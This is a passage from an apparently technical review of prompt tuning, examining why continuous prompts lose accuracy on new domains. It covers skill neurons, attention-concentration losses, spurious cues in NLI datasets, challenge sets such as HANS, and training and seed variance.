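Two further tests suggest that these neurons matter and existed before the prompt was trained. Adding random noise to the top skill neurons for a dataset of tweets reduced accuracy on that dataset much more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons. Noise in the neurons found with SST-2 and IMDB also reduced accuracy more than noise in neurons from other types of task, so the model uses some of the same neurons for different sentiment datasets. The best neurons still reached 78.1% accuracy on SST-2 with random,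 untrained prompts, compared with 52.8% in a model with random weights.

The ability to distinguish positive from negative text therefore seems to come largely from pretraining. When a prompt loses accuracy on a new sentiment dataset, the frozen model probably still has this ability, but the prompt uses it less well there.

When Wang and colleagues calculated neuron overlap using only the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task, its average correlation with transfer accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.71. They used seven tasks and a smaller model, so these values are not directly comparable with those for RoBERTa-large and T5-XXL.

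The improved measure has a practical drawback for domain generalisation. Finding the target's skill neurons requires labelled examples from the target, and someone who has those could test each prompt on them instead.

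## Does attention to the prompt explain which prompts transfer?

Attention to the prompt may explain part of why some prompts transfer better than others, but no experiment so far shows that it is the cause. Li and colleagues propose that a prompt transfers better when the model's deep layers give it a lot of attention, and a similar amount for every input. The six prompts in their pilot roughly fit this pattern, and a training loss based on it raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 1 to 2 points on average. However, the six prompts also differ in other ways that could explain their accuracy, and part of the loss rewards something other than steady attention.

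### Concentration strength and fluctuation

Concentration is the share of attention that the predicting position, such as the gap for the label word, gives to the prompt tokens. Let *a*ᵢ(*x*) be its attention to prompt token *i* in a given layer when the input is *x*. For a prompt of *L* tokens,

$$c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i(x)$$

Concentration strength is the mean of *c* over a set of *M* inputs, and concentration fluctuation is its standard deviation:

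$$\text{Strength} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} c(x_m), \qquad \text{Fluctuation} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(c(x_m) - \text{Strength}\big)^2}$$

Suppose a prompt has concentrations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three reviews. Its strength is 0.6 and its fluctuation is 0.08. A prompt with concentrations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has the same strength but a fluctuation of 0.24, so it should transfer less well under the hypothesis.

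More attention to the prompt can't always be better, because a prompt that receives nearly all of the attention leaves almost none for the review. In RoBERTa, however, prompt positions can carry information about the review, so a model that attends mostly to the prompt may still be using the review through those positions.

### Six prompts and one target

Li and colleagues measured how much attention RoBERTa-large gave their six pilot prompts on 1,000 random reviews from MR, the target, and averaged the results over ten seeds. The table lists the six prompts by accuracy and uses the paper's labels for the training sets.

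| Type of prompt | Training set | Accuracy on MR |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | SST-2 | 86.15 |
| Text prompt found by reinforcement learning | SST-2 | 84.90 |
| Worked examples | CR | 83.85 |
| Continuous prompt | SST-2 | 63.40 |
| Text prompt found by reinforcement learning | CR | 63.15 |
| Continuous prompt | CR | 55.53 |

The most accurate prompt had the lowest fluctuation and the highest strength, above 0.8 in layer 21 and 0.7 in layer 23. To show that fluctuation matters apart from strength, Li and colleagues compare the SST-2 continuous prompt with the CR worked examples. The two had similar strength, but the worked examples had lower fluctuation and were 20 points more accurate.

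These two prompts have little else in common. One is five trained vectors, and the other is a pair of labelled reviews in English. The labelled reviews show the model the format of the task and contain both label words, "negative" and "positive", which could raise accuracy on any set of reviews. The model may also attend strongly to those words when it fills the gap with one of them. Attention and accuracy would then rise together even if the extra attention did not improve transfer.

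Position differs too. The worked examples stand before the review, while the other prompts stand between the review and the gap.

Comparing prompts of the same type removes some of these problems but leaves only three pairs. In each pair, the SST-2 prompt is 2 to 22 points more accurate than the CR prompt. The prompts in each pair differ in training data as well as attention, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two either.

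The pilot's measure of attention may also favor longer prompts. To compare prompts of different lengths, Li and colleagues counted only the four tokens in each prompt that received the most attention. Those four make up nearly all of a five-vector continuous prompt, but worked examples run to dozens of tokens, so a few of them are more likely to receive a lot of attention.

The pilot also measured attention on reviews from the target domain. A user without target texts would have to measure attention on source texts instead, and the pilot doesn't test whether attention on source texts predicts accuracy on the target domain.

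### Turning the hypothesis into a loss

Li and colleagues add two terms to the usual training loss, both calculated on source data:

$$L = \lambda_{ce}L_{ce} + \lambda_{cs}L_{cs} + \lambda_{cf}L_{cf}$$

The term *L*ce is the usual cross-entropy. The strength term is

$$L_{cs} = 1 - \text{Strength}$$

Because attention sums to 1, *L*cs is the average attention to everything except the prompt. Training lowers *L*cs by changing the prompt vectors so that the gap attends to them more.

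The last term is supposed to reduce fluctuation. For each training example *i*, it uses the vector *C*ᵢ of attention to each prompt token, instead of the sum. With *P*(*i*) for the other examples that have the same label,

$$L_{cf} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C_j)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. This contrastive loss falls as attention vectors become more similar for reviews with the same label and less similar for reviews with different labels.

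This term can be low even when fluctuation is high, because cosine similarity depends on a vector's direction and not its length. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, which receive attention of (0.2, 0.2) in one positive review and (0.4, 0.4) in another. The cosine similarity is 1, the best possible value, although the concentrations are 0.4 and 0.8. If the attention is instead (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), both concentrations are 0.5, so there is no fluctuation, but the similarity is only 0.47.

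The contrastive term also trains the model to attend to different prompt tokens for positive and negative reviews. This could improve classification by making the two classes easier to tell apart, even if total attention to the prompt doesn't become steadier.

The weights on the terms vary by method. Prompt tuning uses 1 for cross-entropy and 0.3 for each of the others. Prefix tuning uses 0.3 for cross-entropy, 0.5 for strength and 0.15 for the contrastive term, so it gives strength more weight than predicting the right label. Li and colleagues don't say how they chose these weights. If they chose them using scores on the target datasets, the reported gains would be somewhat too high.

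### Results with one term and with both

The full loss raised average accuracy on unseen datasets for all three kinds of continuous prompt. This table gives the change in accuracy from ordinary training, in points averaged over the six targets.

| Method | Strength term only | Contrastive term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | +0.34 | +0.49 | +1.47 |
| Prefix tuning | +0.37 | +0.91 | +1.78 |
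| P-tuning v2 | −0.57 | +0.36 | +1.02 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.59 | +1.42 |

With both the strength and contrastive terms, accuracy rose in all 18 combinations of method and target. The strength term alone is the most direct test of the idea that more attention helps. It made almost no difference on average and lowered accuracy in eight combinations, including by 1.8 points for P-tuning v2 on QNLI. The contrastive term alone lowered accuracy in three.

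Li and colleagues conclude that attention to the prompt must be both strong and steady. Using the two terms together gains more than the sum of their separate gains, which is consistent with that conclusion. The same result could occur if the contrastive term helped by separating the classes, and did so more effectively once the prompt received more attention.

Half of the 18 gains are smaller than the spread the paper reports for the accuracy of ordinary training. Comparing each gain with its standard error would be a fairer test, but it again assumes that the spreads are standard deviations over the ten seeds.

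| Target | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | +1.46 (1.7) | +2.38 (1.4) | +1.15 (0.7) |
| SST-2 | +4.03 (1.2) | +1.82 (0.2) | +1.02 (0.7) |
| MR | +0.77 (1.4) | +2.02 (0.3) | +1.37 (0.2) |
| WNLI | +1.28 (0.7) | +1.79 (0.1) | +1.24 (0.1) |
| QNLI | +0.48 (0.6) | +1.44 (0.1) | +1.07 (0.4) |
| RTE | +0.76 (0.7) | +1.24 (0.1) | +0.26 (0.6) |

The brackets give approximate standard errors, treating the runs with and without the loss as independent. Nine gains are more than twice their standard error. Five of these are for prefix tuning, where the improvement is clearly more than seed noise on every target except CR. For prompt tuning, only the gain on SST-2 is more than twice its standard error. No method has a gain that large on CR, the one sentiment target whose subject is missing from the training data.

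The gain for prompt tuning on SST-2 also depends on the starting vectors. It was 3.9 to 4.9 points with four of the five ways of choosing them, but only 1.6 points when the prompt started from words in the task's data. With ordinary training, starting from those words was already 1.8 points more accurate than a random start. The loss may therefore help partly by making up for a poor start.

Accuracy on the training datasets hardly changed, falling by 0.4 points on average for prompt tuning and rising by less than 0.1 for the other two. This favours the method, because accuracy should have risen on those datasets as well if the loss simply trained better prompts.

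The gains are small compared with the transfer losses. For prefix tuning, the average loss fell from 6.93 to 5.19 points, so about three quarters of it remained.

The loss had a similar effect on GPT-2 small, improving prompt tuning by an average of 1.0 point over the same six targets, although the three inference scores stayed close to chance. Li and colleagues also built a version that selects text prompts by the attention they receive, which gained 2.16 points on average.

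### Did attention produce the gains?

Li and colleagues measured last-layer attention before and after adding the loss to prompt tuning, for two of the targets.

| Target | Training | Strength | Fluctuation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ordinary | 0.523 | 0.062 | 65.51 |
| SST-2 | With both terms | 0.578 | 0.054 | 69.36 |
| QNLI | Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.061 | 49.83 |
| QNLI | With both terms | 0.537 | 0.062 | 50.31 |

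On SST-2, strength rose, fluctuation fell and accuracy improved by almost 4 points. On QNLI, strength also rose, but fluctuation increased slightly and accuracy barely improved. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to the increase in fluctuation.

That increase was only 0.001. A simpler explanation is that even the prompts trained on QNLI did no better than guessing, so there was nothing to transfer. Steadier attention to such a prompt would probably not have helped.

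The QNLI figures also show that high concentration is not enough for accuracy. After training with the loss, the QNLI prompt received more attention than the ordinary SST-2 prompt (0.537 against 0.523), but the model's accuracy on QNLI was still no better than guessing. A user therefore couldn't tell from concentration strength alone which prompt worked. Because the tasks differ, this doesn't rule out a link between concentration and accuracy within one task.

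A contrastive loss can improve generalisation without involving attention to a prompt. *Learning Beyond Domains*, by Li and colleagues, a different group, trains all the weights of RoBERTa-base with a contrastive term that pulls together the sentence representations of reviews with the same label. On the Amazon reviews, this term made no difference on its own, but it raised the average F1 on unseen categories by about 0.5 points when combined with a term that trains the model on wrong domain labels. The model and training differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result is a reason to doubt that attention explains the whole gain from a loss that contains a contrastive term.

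Three more experiments would help separate the explanations. The first would apply the same contrastive term to the model's output representations instead of its attention. If accuracy rose as much, attention would not be needed to explain the gain. The second would replace the contrastive term with fluctuation itself, which is easy to compute and has a gradient. The third would reverse the strength term so that training lowers attention to the prompt. If attention is the cause, accuracy on unseen datasets should fall.

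Independent evidence is scarce. No other group appears to have repeated the pilot or the main experiments. *Learning Beyond Domains* compares its method with nine others, but not with the concentration loss. In the slides for their paper, Li and colleagues list a systematic study of more prompts and attention patterns as future work.

### Attention weights as explanations

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether attention weights show what a model's prediction depends on. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. They also found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction.

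*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes two tests of how much a model's output depends on its attention weights. One shuffled a trained model's attention weights and measured how much the output changed. The other searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output nearly the same. In one example, the model answers a question about where Sandra went, and its original attention is on "garden", the right place. Alternative weights focused elsewhere lead to a similar output.

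A reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" challenged the assumptions behind these tests. It found that the alternative weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022). Finding other weights that give the same answer for one input doesn't show that the learned weights are arbitrary.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a position between the two. They changed attention weights in trained text classifiers and observed the effect on the predictions. Larger weights tended to have more effect, but the relationship was noisy, and rankings based on gradients often predicted the effect better. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) is more favourable to attention, concluding that the weights can stand in for an explanation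 in text classification, though how well depends on the type of attention and the rest of the model.

The debate suggests that concentration is a rough indicator of a prompt's influence, because it counts the attention weights but leaves out the value vectors they multiply. A prompt token with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 makes a contribution of length 0.05. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 makes a contribution of length 0.2, which is four times as large.

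Tokens can also attract attention for reasons unrelated to the task. Language models often attend heavily to a position, called an attention sink, whose content contributes little. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) created sinks in five models by forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. Applying this restriction in just the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect of applying it in every layer, while applying it in middle or late layers had almost no effect. A token can therefore receive high attention in deep layers because of what it attended to in the first few.

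Continuous prompts may behave similarly. *All You Need is One* (2025) examined T5-base with ten trained vectors and found that the prompt positions mostly attend to one another and interact little with the input. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, because it concerns the attention that prompt positions give, while concentration concerns the attention they receive. But it raises the possibility that a prompt with high concentration is partly a sink. Comparing the prompt's attention weights with its contributions to the output would help test this.

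More recent work on a larger model suggests that a prompt can keep working when it has to compete with other prompts for the model's attention. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate prompts of 256 vectors for mathematics, code, science and instruction following, all for the same frozen model built on Qwen3-4B. They then put all four in the input together, so each prompt shared attention with 768 other trained vectors. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the model scored 80.9% with the mathematics prompt alone and 80.5% with all four.

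This stability depended on training with unrelated text, which Zhang and colleagues put in front of the prompt in half of the examples. When trained without it, the four prompts together scored 77.0% on the same problems. Their loss has no attention term, so training in varied contexts can make a prompt more robust without explicitly rewarding concentrated attention. The test changed the context but not the domain of the problems, and the scores don't measure how much attention each prompt received.

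The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to change attention while keeping the prompt fixed. A method from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026) could be adapted for this. It steers a model's attention towards chosen parts of a written prompt during inference, to make the model follow instructions more reliably. Applied to a continuous prompt trained on film reviews, similar steering could raise or lower the prompt's concentration on camera reviews without changing its trained vectors. If accuracy on the camera reviews rose and fell with concentration, that would be much stronger evidence than a comparison of six different prompts.

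## Do prompts learn cues that hold only in the source data?

Continuous prompts seem to learn some cues that hold only in their training data. The best evidence comes from prompts trained on SNLI, but it shows only a correlation and covers only one dataset. No study appears to have measured how much such cues lower a prompt's accuracy on a new domain, or to have tested continuous prompts with a frozen model on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts in natural language inference.

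### Where misleading cues come from

A spurious cue is a feature of the text that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) gives an example from sentiment classification. In SST-2, the name "Spielberg" appears mostly in reviews labeled positive, so a model trained on them may treat the name itself as a sign of positive sentiment.

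In natural language inference, negation is a common cue. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that models tend to predict contradiction whenever the input contains a word such as "never" or "no". The cue comes from how people made the datasets. For SNLI and MNLI, annotators were given one sentence, the premise, and wrote a second, the hypothesis, that the premise entailed, contradicted or left open (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*). An easy way to contradict "Two children are playing in a park" is to write "Nobody is playing".

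Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts, and these can be strong enough to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Word overlap is another artefact. Entailed hypotheses are shorter on average than neutral ones, and Du and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators often wrote the entailed ones by deleting words from the premise.

These cues may not hold in other text. For example, a contract that forbids subletting entails the hypothesis "The tenant may not sublet", even though the hypothesis contains a negation. The invented counts below compare two prompts. With the first, the model classifies every pair by its meaning. With the second, it predicts contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a negation word. Both prompts produce the right label for 75% of the pairs without negation.

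| Per 1,000 pairs | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses with a negation word | 100 | 300 |
| Contradictions among them | 80 | 120 |
| Correct on these pairs, using meaning | 75 | 225 |
| Correct on these pairs, using the cue | 80 | 120 |
| Overall accuracy, using meaning | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Overall accuracy, using the cue | 75.5% | 64.5% |

The cue raises source accuracy by half a point but lowers target accuracy by 10.5 points, so choosing a checkpoint by source accuracy would favour the prompt that does worse on the target.

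The loss in accuracy depends on how often the cue appears in the target domain. A prompt that relies on "Spielberg" would lose little accuracy on camera reviews, where the name is rare, but could lose more on a new set of film reviews.

Small training sets also contain cues that arise by chance. With 64 training examples, half of them positive, a neutral word that occurs in three of them has about a 24% chance of appearing with only one label. Many neutral words will therefore seem to predict sentiment.

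### Describing what a prompt encodes

In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) looked for spurious cues in prompts trained on SNLI. They used the frozen model to turn a prompt's vectors into a sentence.

1. Train ten prompts of 14 vectors each, with different random starting values, and save each one at several points over eight passes through the data.
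2. Run the model on a saved prompt and record the internal vectors at its 14 positions in one layer.
3. Give the same model a written question: "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task". Follow it with 14 placeholder tokens.
4. While the model processes the question, replace the placeholders' internal vectors with the recorded ones, then let it write an answer.
5. Count the words in the answer that have known spurious correlations with an SNLI label. Ramati and colleagues used the five strongest for each label, from a list in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022).
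6. Compare the counts with those for untrained prompts.

The biased words became more frequent from the start of training. Two comparison groups, one of common words and one of random words from the answers, became slightly less frequent.

Ramati and colleagues then checked whether the prompts' predictions were biased too. For each biased word, they took the SNLI examples containing it and subtracted the percentage that actually have the associated label from the percentage predicted to have it. In their illustration, 65% of examples with the word "outside" are entailments. If the model predicts entailment for 70% of the examples with that word, the bias is 5 percentage points.

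Biased words generally had a positive bias when they appeared in the description and a bias centred around zero when they did not. A sign test of this difference gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

That p-value probably overstates the certainty. A sign test treats its observations as independent, but the roughly 1,200 combinations here come from ten prompts, eight saved versions of each, and 15 words, and versions of the same prompt resemble one another. The p-value also doesn't measure how large the bias is.

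Training time could explain part of the correlation, because both the descriptions and the predictions change as training continues. Ramati and colleagues acknowledge that they did no causal analysis. One causal test would be to edit a description, convert it back into a prompt and see whether the predictions change.

The descriptions do seem to reflect something real about the prompts. For other tasks, such as sentiment and news topics, they named the task and its labels more accurately when the prompt was more accurate. On SST-5, a film-review dataset with five classes, some descriptions mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". With those prompts, the model also did poorly on the extreme classes, labelling 50.1% of the "terrible" reviews as "bad".

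The experiment didn't test the SNLI prompts on a second dataset, so we don't know how much relying on such cues lowers accuracy in transfer. Even a test on MNLI might not reveal the drop, because annotators wrote the hypotheses for both datasets in the same way, and a negation cue learned from SNLI could still help on MNLI. The 7-point loss that Su and colleagues measured from SNLI to MNLI therefore doesn't show how much a prompt depends on such cues.

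### Nearest words and their limits

A simpler way to interpret a prompt is to find the vocabulary words whose embeddings are closest to its vectors. Lester and colleagues did this with prompts trained on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, and often found "science", "technology" and "engineering". About 20% of BoolQ questions are in the category "Nature/Science", and the researchers suggest that the prompt may prime the model to interpret its input in a scientific context.

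If so, part of the prompt would describe the source domain instead of the task, and could mislead the model on questions about other subjects. Lester and colleagues present this only as a possibility. The nearest words may also reflect the prompt's starting values, since a vector that starts as the embedding of a class name often still has that name among its nearest words after training.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, show why nearest words are weak evidence. They trained prompts for GPT-2 to solve a task while staying close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. With *P* for the prompt, *D* for the unrelated text and ℓ for the usual loss, they minimised

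$$\ell(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(P, D)$$

where γ, usually 0.01, sets the importance of staying close. They used 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On SST-2, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, although the nearest words matched the unrelated text almost exactly. In one case, the nearest words spelled out a line of computer code, yet the prompt classified SST-5 reviews with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary prompt.

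Infinitely many vectors have the same nearest word, and small differences between them can have large effects after many layers. Prompts kept close to a correct description of the task did no better than those kept close to irrelevant text. Keeping prompts close to a given text also reduced accuracy less in larger models, by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately pulled their prompts towards these texts, so their results show that misleading prompts exist, not that ordinary prompts have meaningless neighbours. The neighbour "science" may still be evidence about the BoolQ prompts, but its presence or absence can't prove whether a prompt depends on the topic.

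Text prompts have a similar problem. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) found that irrelevant text can steer newer models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, so even a prompt made of real words may not describe what it makes the model do.

This objection applies less to the descriptions in Ramati and colleagues' experiment, because they are based on vectors from inside the model and describe the prompt as a whole. Someone might still be able to train a prompt that produces a misleading description.

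### HANS and other challenge sets

A more direct test uses examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer. HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), does this for word overlap. For example, "The managers near the scientist resigned" does not entail "The scientist resigned", although every word of the second sentence is in the first.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes how HANS works. It tests three shortcuts, which are to predict entailment when the hypothesis:

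- uses words from the premise in any order,
- repeats a continuous sequence of its words, or
- repeats a complete grammatical part of it, such as a clause.

For each shortcut, five sentence templates produce pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, and five produce pairs where it fails. Random guessing and always following the shortcuts both score 50%.

The experiments closest to a test of continuous prompts change the model's weights. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) gave RoBERTa-large a text prompt and fine-tuned it on 512 examples per label. They used HANS to test models trained on MNLI, PAWS for models trained on the Quora question pairs, and the Scramble Test for models trained on SNLI. All three test sets contain pairs that share many words but differ in meaning. The table shows F1 for PAWS and accuracy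 for the others.

| Weights trained | MNLI | HANS | PAWS | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 62.6 | 51.8 | 64.7 |
| All | 84.3 | 54.8 | 29.6 | 50.1 |
| Top 12 layers | 83.5 | 54.3 | 35.3 | 50.5 |
| Top 6 layers | 76.5 | 61.6 | 35.6 | 45.3 |
| All, with a penalty for moving from the pretrained values | 82.7 | 60.2 | 37.1 | 55.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the model did poorly on MNLI but better than chance on HANS. Fine-tuning raised its MNLI score by 33 points and lowered its HANS score by 8. On HANS pairs where word overlap suggests entailment but the right answer is non-entailment, median accuracy fell below 10%. The model had evidently learned from the training data to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment.

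Keeping the weights close to their original values helped on all three challenge sets. Training only the top six layers and freezing the rest restored most of the HANS score, but it gave the worst result on the Scramble Test and reduced accuracy on MNLI. A continuous prompt leaves every weight unchanged, so these results give some reason to expect it to do better than full fine-tuning. However, the prompt is still trained on the same data, including its artefacts.

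In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) compared fully fine-tuned RoBERTa models with frozen LLaMA and Alpaca models that had written examples in the input instead of a continuous prompt. The frozen models lost a smaller share of their score on challenge sets, including HANS and PAWS. But they were also much larger, with 7 to 65 billion weights, and were given only a few examples, so freezing may not explain the difference.

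*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that large frozen models given text prompts also use shortcuts, such as inferring entailment when the hypothesis repeats parts of the premise.

A researcher could test continuous prompts fairly by training them on MNLI, fully fine-tuning copies of the same model on the same data, and comparing the HANS scores of prompted and fine-tuned models that have equal MNLI accuracy. Each method would need more than one run, because in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), fine-tuned models with similar MNLI scores ranged from 5% to 55% on one HANS category.

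### Is a prompt too small to learn a shortcut?

Lester and colleagues argued that a prompt is less able to memorise spurious cues because it has few trained numbers. Hosseini and colleagues gave a similar reason for using prompt tuning to train a model to write inference examples. They trained 100 vectors on MNLI for FLAN-PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, and fully fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion weights on the same task for comparison. The T5 model often copied part of the premise to make an entailment or added a negation to make a contradiction, while the prompt-tuned model wrote more varied hypotheses.

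This fits the argument, but one model was 180 times larger than the other, which could explain the result. Du and colleagues report that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa rely less on artefacts than smaller ones. Shortcut learning may therefore decrease with the number of weights in a model but increase with the number trained for a task.

*Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of who is likely to believe misinformation, varies how many weights are trained in the same models. After full fine-tuning, removing a shortcut feature changed 11% of a Qwen model's predictions on one dataset. It changed none when only the output layer was trained. This supports the idea that training fewer weights reduces reliance on shortcuts. The result may not apply to prompts, however, because a prompt can alter the model's features and an output layer can only reuse them.

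Other evidence suggests that a prompt has enough capacity to learn simple patterns in a dataset. Hosseini and colleagues found that their prompt-tuned model reproduced MNLI's balance of labels using a prompt of 100 vectors, with 31% to 35% of its examples in each class. A rule that links negation to contradiction is also simple, and a pretrained model can presumably already recognise negation. If prompts mainly select abilities the model already has, as Petrov and colleagues propose, a prompt may need very few trained parameters to select this one.

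Limiting the number of trained values also can't help when two rules fit the data equally well. Gao, Zhang and colleagues built such a case from arithmetic problems in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026). In every training example, the answer was both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule in 65.3% of test cases where the two disagreed, and the second in 34.7%. Training a prompt on the same examples would provide no information about which rule was intended, however few vectors the prompt had.

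A prompt's small size is therefore more likely to keep it from learning rare cues than common ones. A short prompt may not have room for hundreds of names like "Spielberg", each of which helps with only a few reviews, but it may have room for the link between negation and contradiction, a single rule that helps with many SNLI examples.

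## How much of the loss comes from poor training, label words or mismatched tasks?

In Li and colleagues' few-shot tests, weak training lowers accuracy more than changing the dataset does. Their inference datasets also use different questions, so some of the apparent loss between domains comes from the change of task. Label words and class proportions can lower accuracy too, but published results show little about how much.

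### Prompts that hardly learned the task

Li and colleagues used plain prompt tuning on a frozen RoBERTa-large and reached 73.8% on SST-2 and 49.7% on QNLI, training and testing on the same dataset each time. Su and colleagues reached 96.1% and 92.4% with the same method and model, and an untrained random prompt scored 50.2% and 51.0% in their tests. Measured against those random-prompt scores, Li and colleagues' SST-2 prompt gained about half as much as Su and colleagues' did, and their QNLI prompt gained nothing.

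| | Li and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 32 from each source dataset | Full training sets: about 67,000 for SST-2 and 105,000 for QNLI |
| Prompt vectors | 5 | 100 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.001 |

On SST-2, Li and colleagues' prompt was therefore 22.3 points below a well-trained one before any change of dataset. Training on other datasets instead lowered accuracy by a further 8.3 points. On QNLI, their prompt was 42.7 points below a well-trained one, and training on other datasets lowered accuracy no further. This split is rough because the two studies may have used different test examples.

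The learning rate may explain much of the shortfall. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so one update usually changes a trained number by no more than about the learning rate. With 64 examples in batches of 32, Li and colleagues' 300 passes through the data amount to about 600 updates. At their learning rate of 0.00002, each number in the prompt would change by only about 600 × 0.00002 = 0.012, even if every update went in the same direction. At Su and colleagues' rate, 12 updates could change it by the same amount.

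Lester and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.3 for T5, which is 15,000 times Li and colleagues' rate. Because they used Adafactor, an optimiser that scales updates differently, that ratio doesn't measure how much faster their prompts moved. The number of updates is easier to compare, and Lester and colleagues made 30,000.

Prompt length and the amount of data could matter too. Lester and colleagues found that T5-XXL did well with one vector, but most T5 models needed more and gained a lot from having at least 20. Five vectors may be too few for RoBERTa-large, which is much smaller than T5-XXL. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) trained BERT on reduced versions of several language-understanding datasets and found that scarce data also hurts full fine-tuning. Neither Li nor Su and colleagues changed these settings one at a time, so their results can't show which matters most.

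### Starting values and random seeds

A prompt that barely moves during training depends heavily on where it starts. This would be consistent with the 5-point spread that Li and colleagues found on SST-2 with different starting vectors. Lester and colleagues also found large differences between starting methods in smaller T5 models, where starting from class names worked best, but the differences disappeared in T5-XXL.

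Results can also vary when only the random seed changes. In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa-base 10 to 20 times on each dataset. They tested prefix tuning because plain prompt tuning does poorly on small models. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation across runs.

| Dataset | Training examples | Prefix tuning | Full fine-tuning |
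|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | About 2,200 | 57.4 ± 8.0 | 73.8 ± 3.2 |
| BoolQ | About 8,500 | 75.4 ± 0.5 | 78.8 ± 0.7 |
| QNLI | About 94,000 | 92.3 ± 0.3 | 92.4 ± 0.1 |

Few of the individual RTE runs may have scored close to the average. In the validation data, 52.7% of pairs are entailments, so a prompt that always produces the answer "entailment" scores 52.7%. If three quarters of the runs did this and the rest scored 71%, the mean would be 57.3% and the standard deviation 7.9 points, close to the real figures. Other mixtures are possible, but in any of them the average would not distinguish a prompt that never learned the task from one that learned it and transferred badly.

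Variation this large can also be mistaken for a transfer loss. If the results for a target-trained prompt and a transferred prompt each have a standard deviation of 8 points across runs, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 11.3 points, about as large as the biggest losses in Li and colleagues' sentiment tests. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is still 3.6 points.

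Chen and colleagues used COPA, a small set of questions about causes and effects, to study why prefix tuning results vary between runs. The standard deviation was about 5 points whether they changed only the starting values, only the order of the training examples, or both. On another dataset, results varied by a similar amount with 1,000 and 2,000 training examples after the same number of updates. Variation rose early in training and then fell, so training that stops after 600 updates may leave the prompt unstable.

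Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on the test examples can also distort the measured transfer loss. When Chen and colleagues did this, prefix tuning's score on half of the RTE validation data rose from 57.8% to 67.2%. If a researcher chose the target-trained prompt this way but not the transferred one, the transfer loss on a dataset like RTE could be overstated by about 9 points.

A badly trained reference prompt instead makes the transfer loss too small. Su and colleagues retrained prompts, starting from a prompt already trained on a similar task. This raised T5-XXL's accuracy on laptop reviews from 76.6% to 84.2%. Before retraining, a prompt trained only on restaurant reviews had beaten the original laptop prompt on laptop reviews, which would give a negative transfer loss. The improvement after retraining suggests that the original laptop prompt was poorly trained.

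Larger models seem to have fewer of these problems. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for RTE on T5-XXL, which averaged 92.6% accuracy, and the best reached 93.5%. They reported results on the same data they used to choose checkpoints, so the true accuracy may be a little lower. Even so, a prompt can learn RTE from about 2,500 examples if the frozen model is good enough.

### Label words

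Jia and Zhang (2022) argue in *Prompt-based Distribution Alignment for Domain Generalization in Text Classification* that prompting can help with new domains because every domain can use the same label words. Li and colleagues' sentiment datasets share the same label words, so a change of label words can't explain the accuracy losses on sentiment.

Li and colleagues' inference datasets each have a different pair of label words. They don't say which pair they used when they trained on two datasets and tested on the third. If they kept each dataset's own pair, the model had to answer with words that the prompt wasn't trained to make likely.

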